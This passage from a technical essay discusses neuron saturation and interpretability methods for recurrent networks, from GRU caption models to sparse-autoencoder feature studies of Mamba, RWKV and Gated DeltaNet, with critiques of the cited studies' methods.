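The phrase "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" probably comes from the middle of a caption, so its published score of 48.44 may include the effect of earlier words. If it does, running the network on those five words alone may not reproduce the score. The phrase "a woman sitting under an" could easily begin a caption, so it might get the same score whether it is run alone or as part of its caption.

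The optimiser's win probably holds whether the five-word passages were scored alone or inside their captions. Scoring them inside their captions would let real text build up activation over more than five words, which should help corpus search more often than it hurts. But it would also make the size of the optimiser's advantage harder to interpret, because the two methods would have used different amounts of text.

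### When many inputs tie

Saturation also hinders both methods. Since tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(4) is 0.999, inputs that push the sum entering tanh past 3 all produce nearly the same activation. Corpus search then ranks passages by tiny differences that may mean nothing. Gradient ascent nearly stops, because the slope at 3 is about 1% of the slope at 0.

Erhan and colleagues' remedy for image networks was to maximise the sum before the squashing function. This doesn't transfer directly to a GRU, because a GRU unit's value mixes candidates from many tokens, each with its own sum. Maximising the sum for the last candidate would leave out the earlier tokens and the gate that controls how much of the candidate gets through.

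Poerner and colleagues said they optimised groups of hidden units because individual units saturate. A group's average reaches 1 only if a single input saturates every member. If an input brings six of a group's ten units to 1 and leaves the others at 0, the average is 0.6, and a better input can still raise it. Averaging therefore makes it possible again to tell strong inputs from weak ones, but the result describes the group and may fit some of its members poorly.

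Their more substantive reason was that GRUs spread information over many units, for which they cited a technical report by Tang and colleagues. *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes the main results. Tang and colleagues trained GRUs and LSTMs to recognise speech, picked 50 units at random from each layer, and recorded their values over 500 utterances. Most GRU values were close to −1 or +1, especially in higher layers, whereas most LSTM cell values were near 0. They suggest that a GRU encodes information in the contrast between units, and that its code is therefore more distributed.

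The distributions show that GRU units often saturate. This isn't direct evidence that information is spread across units, since a unit that switches between −1 and +1 could also cleanly detect a single feature. The networks also processed short frames of sound, not words, so a caption model may behave differently.

If Imaginet's units do resemble these, single-unit lists need particular care. If a unit is near +1 at 30% of the 260,000 tokens in a set of captions, about 78,000 positions are almost tied for the 20 places on its list. Ranking tokens by the change in activation, h_t − h_(t−1), may be more informative because it picks out the words that switch the unit on. In the earlier example where the activation climbed to 0.74, the trigger raised it by 0.6, while each later word added at most 0.04.

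Tang and colleagues also inserted a burst of noise into the speech and compared the cell values with and without it. In the GRU the effect lasted only a few frames, but in some LSTM cells it lasted almost to the end of the utterance. If the same is true for text, short windows will mislead researchers more often with LSTMs than with GRUs.

### Newer recurrent language models

Since 2024, researchers have applied related methods to a new generation of recurrent language models, including Mamba and RWKV. Like a GRU, these models compress all earlier text into a state of fixed size. In Mamba, each layer updates its state as

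h_i = a_i ⊙ h_(i−1) + b_i

where a_i and b_i depend on the layer's inputs at the current token and the three before it. Old values can therefore persist, as in a GRU, but this update contains no tanh that would confine the state to a range from −1 to 1.

The studies below use learned features instead of neurons. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) give two reasons in *Towards Universality*: Mamba has no close counterpart to the neurons that researchers usually study in transformers, and a direct comparison of individual neurons in the two found almost no matches. They trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors that pass from layer to layer in Mamba-130M and in Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size. Across a million tokens of web text, the average correlation between a Pythia feature and its best match in Mamba was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for its best match in a second Pythia model trained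 from a different random start. RWKV gave similar results.

To judge what the features responded to, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the ten 17-token samples that activated each feature most. Features that respond to a single token tended to match better than complex ones. A 17-token sample is much less likely than a three-word window to leave out the cause of an activation, but it could still miss one from an earlier paragraph.

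Researchers found a small delay in Mamba's memory. They gave the model random sequences in which token A came before token B and A appeared again later, so that the model should predict B. In the layer that mattered most, changing the input to the recurrent state at B had almost no effect, but changing it one token later lowered the score for B by 9.1 to 16.8. Information about a token can therefore enter the state one token late. If a researcher sorted contexts by a coordinate of this state, the printed text might regularly end one token after the relevant one.

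In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) searched 10 million tokens of Wikipedia for the contexts that most strongly activated features. One Mamba feature was active at a slash in a web address, the hyphen in "K-12" and the capitals "IVAN" in a Spanish phrase. Its closest match in a small Pythia model was active only at line breaks after "5:00" in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces unrelated patterns into one feature. However, this is only one pair, and the Pythia autoencoder had 32,768 features to Mamba's 12,288, so it could separate patterns more finely.

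Their claim that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with Pythia's is also weak. They counted a pair as aligned if both features were active on more than 35% of the tokens where at least one was. They set this threshold after seeing the scores, which peaked at about 41%, and had no random baseline. Two unrelated features, each active on 52% of tokens, would pass by chance. Sparse features should be active far less often than that, but a baseline would have shown whether chance could explain the matches.

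Those features come from the vectors passed between layers. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) studied the recurrent memory itself, so this work is the closest to the study of hidden units in Imaginet. In models such as Gated DeltaNet, the memory is a matrix, and each token adds a simple matrix to it. Young trained an autoencoder whose features have the same form as these additions. On real text, one feature was active at punctuation next to list numbers, and another at pieces of newly introduced proper names.

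Young then replaced the model's own addition with the learned feature. This changed the output less than deleting the addition did on 92.4% of the tested positions, and on 88.1% for a Mamba-2 model. These results show that a feature can stand in for what the model writes to memory, which a list of top contexts does not show. However, fewer than 1% of the features reappeared when Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, so a label may apply to only one training run.

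Young's formula for a feature's later effect contains a product of forget gates, much like the product of 1 − z terms in a GRU. It predicted changes in word scores for one part of a small Gated DeltaNet model (R² = 0.98), but failed on Mamba-2 and on a larger model. Carry-over can therefore be measured in these networks, but the calculation depends on the design. The same approach could be tried on xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, because one of its variants has a similar matrix memory.

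All three studies identify features from real text. Optimising inputs should also be possible, since Mamba and RWKV are differentiable language models and so meet EPO's requirements. A researcher could save a model's state after a thousand words of real text and optimise the next ten. Each step would take no more computation than after a short opening. Repeating this with several texts would show whether a feature's best input depends on the preceding text.
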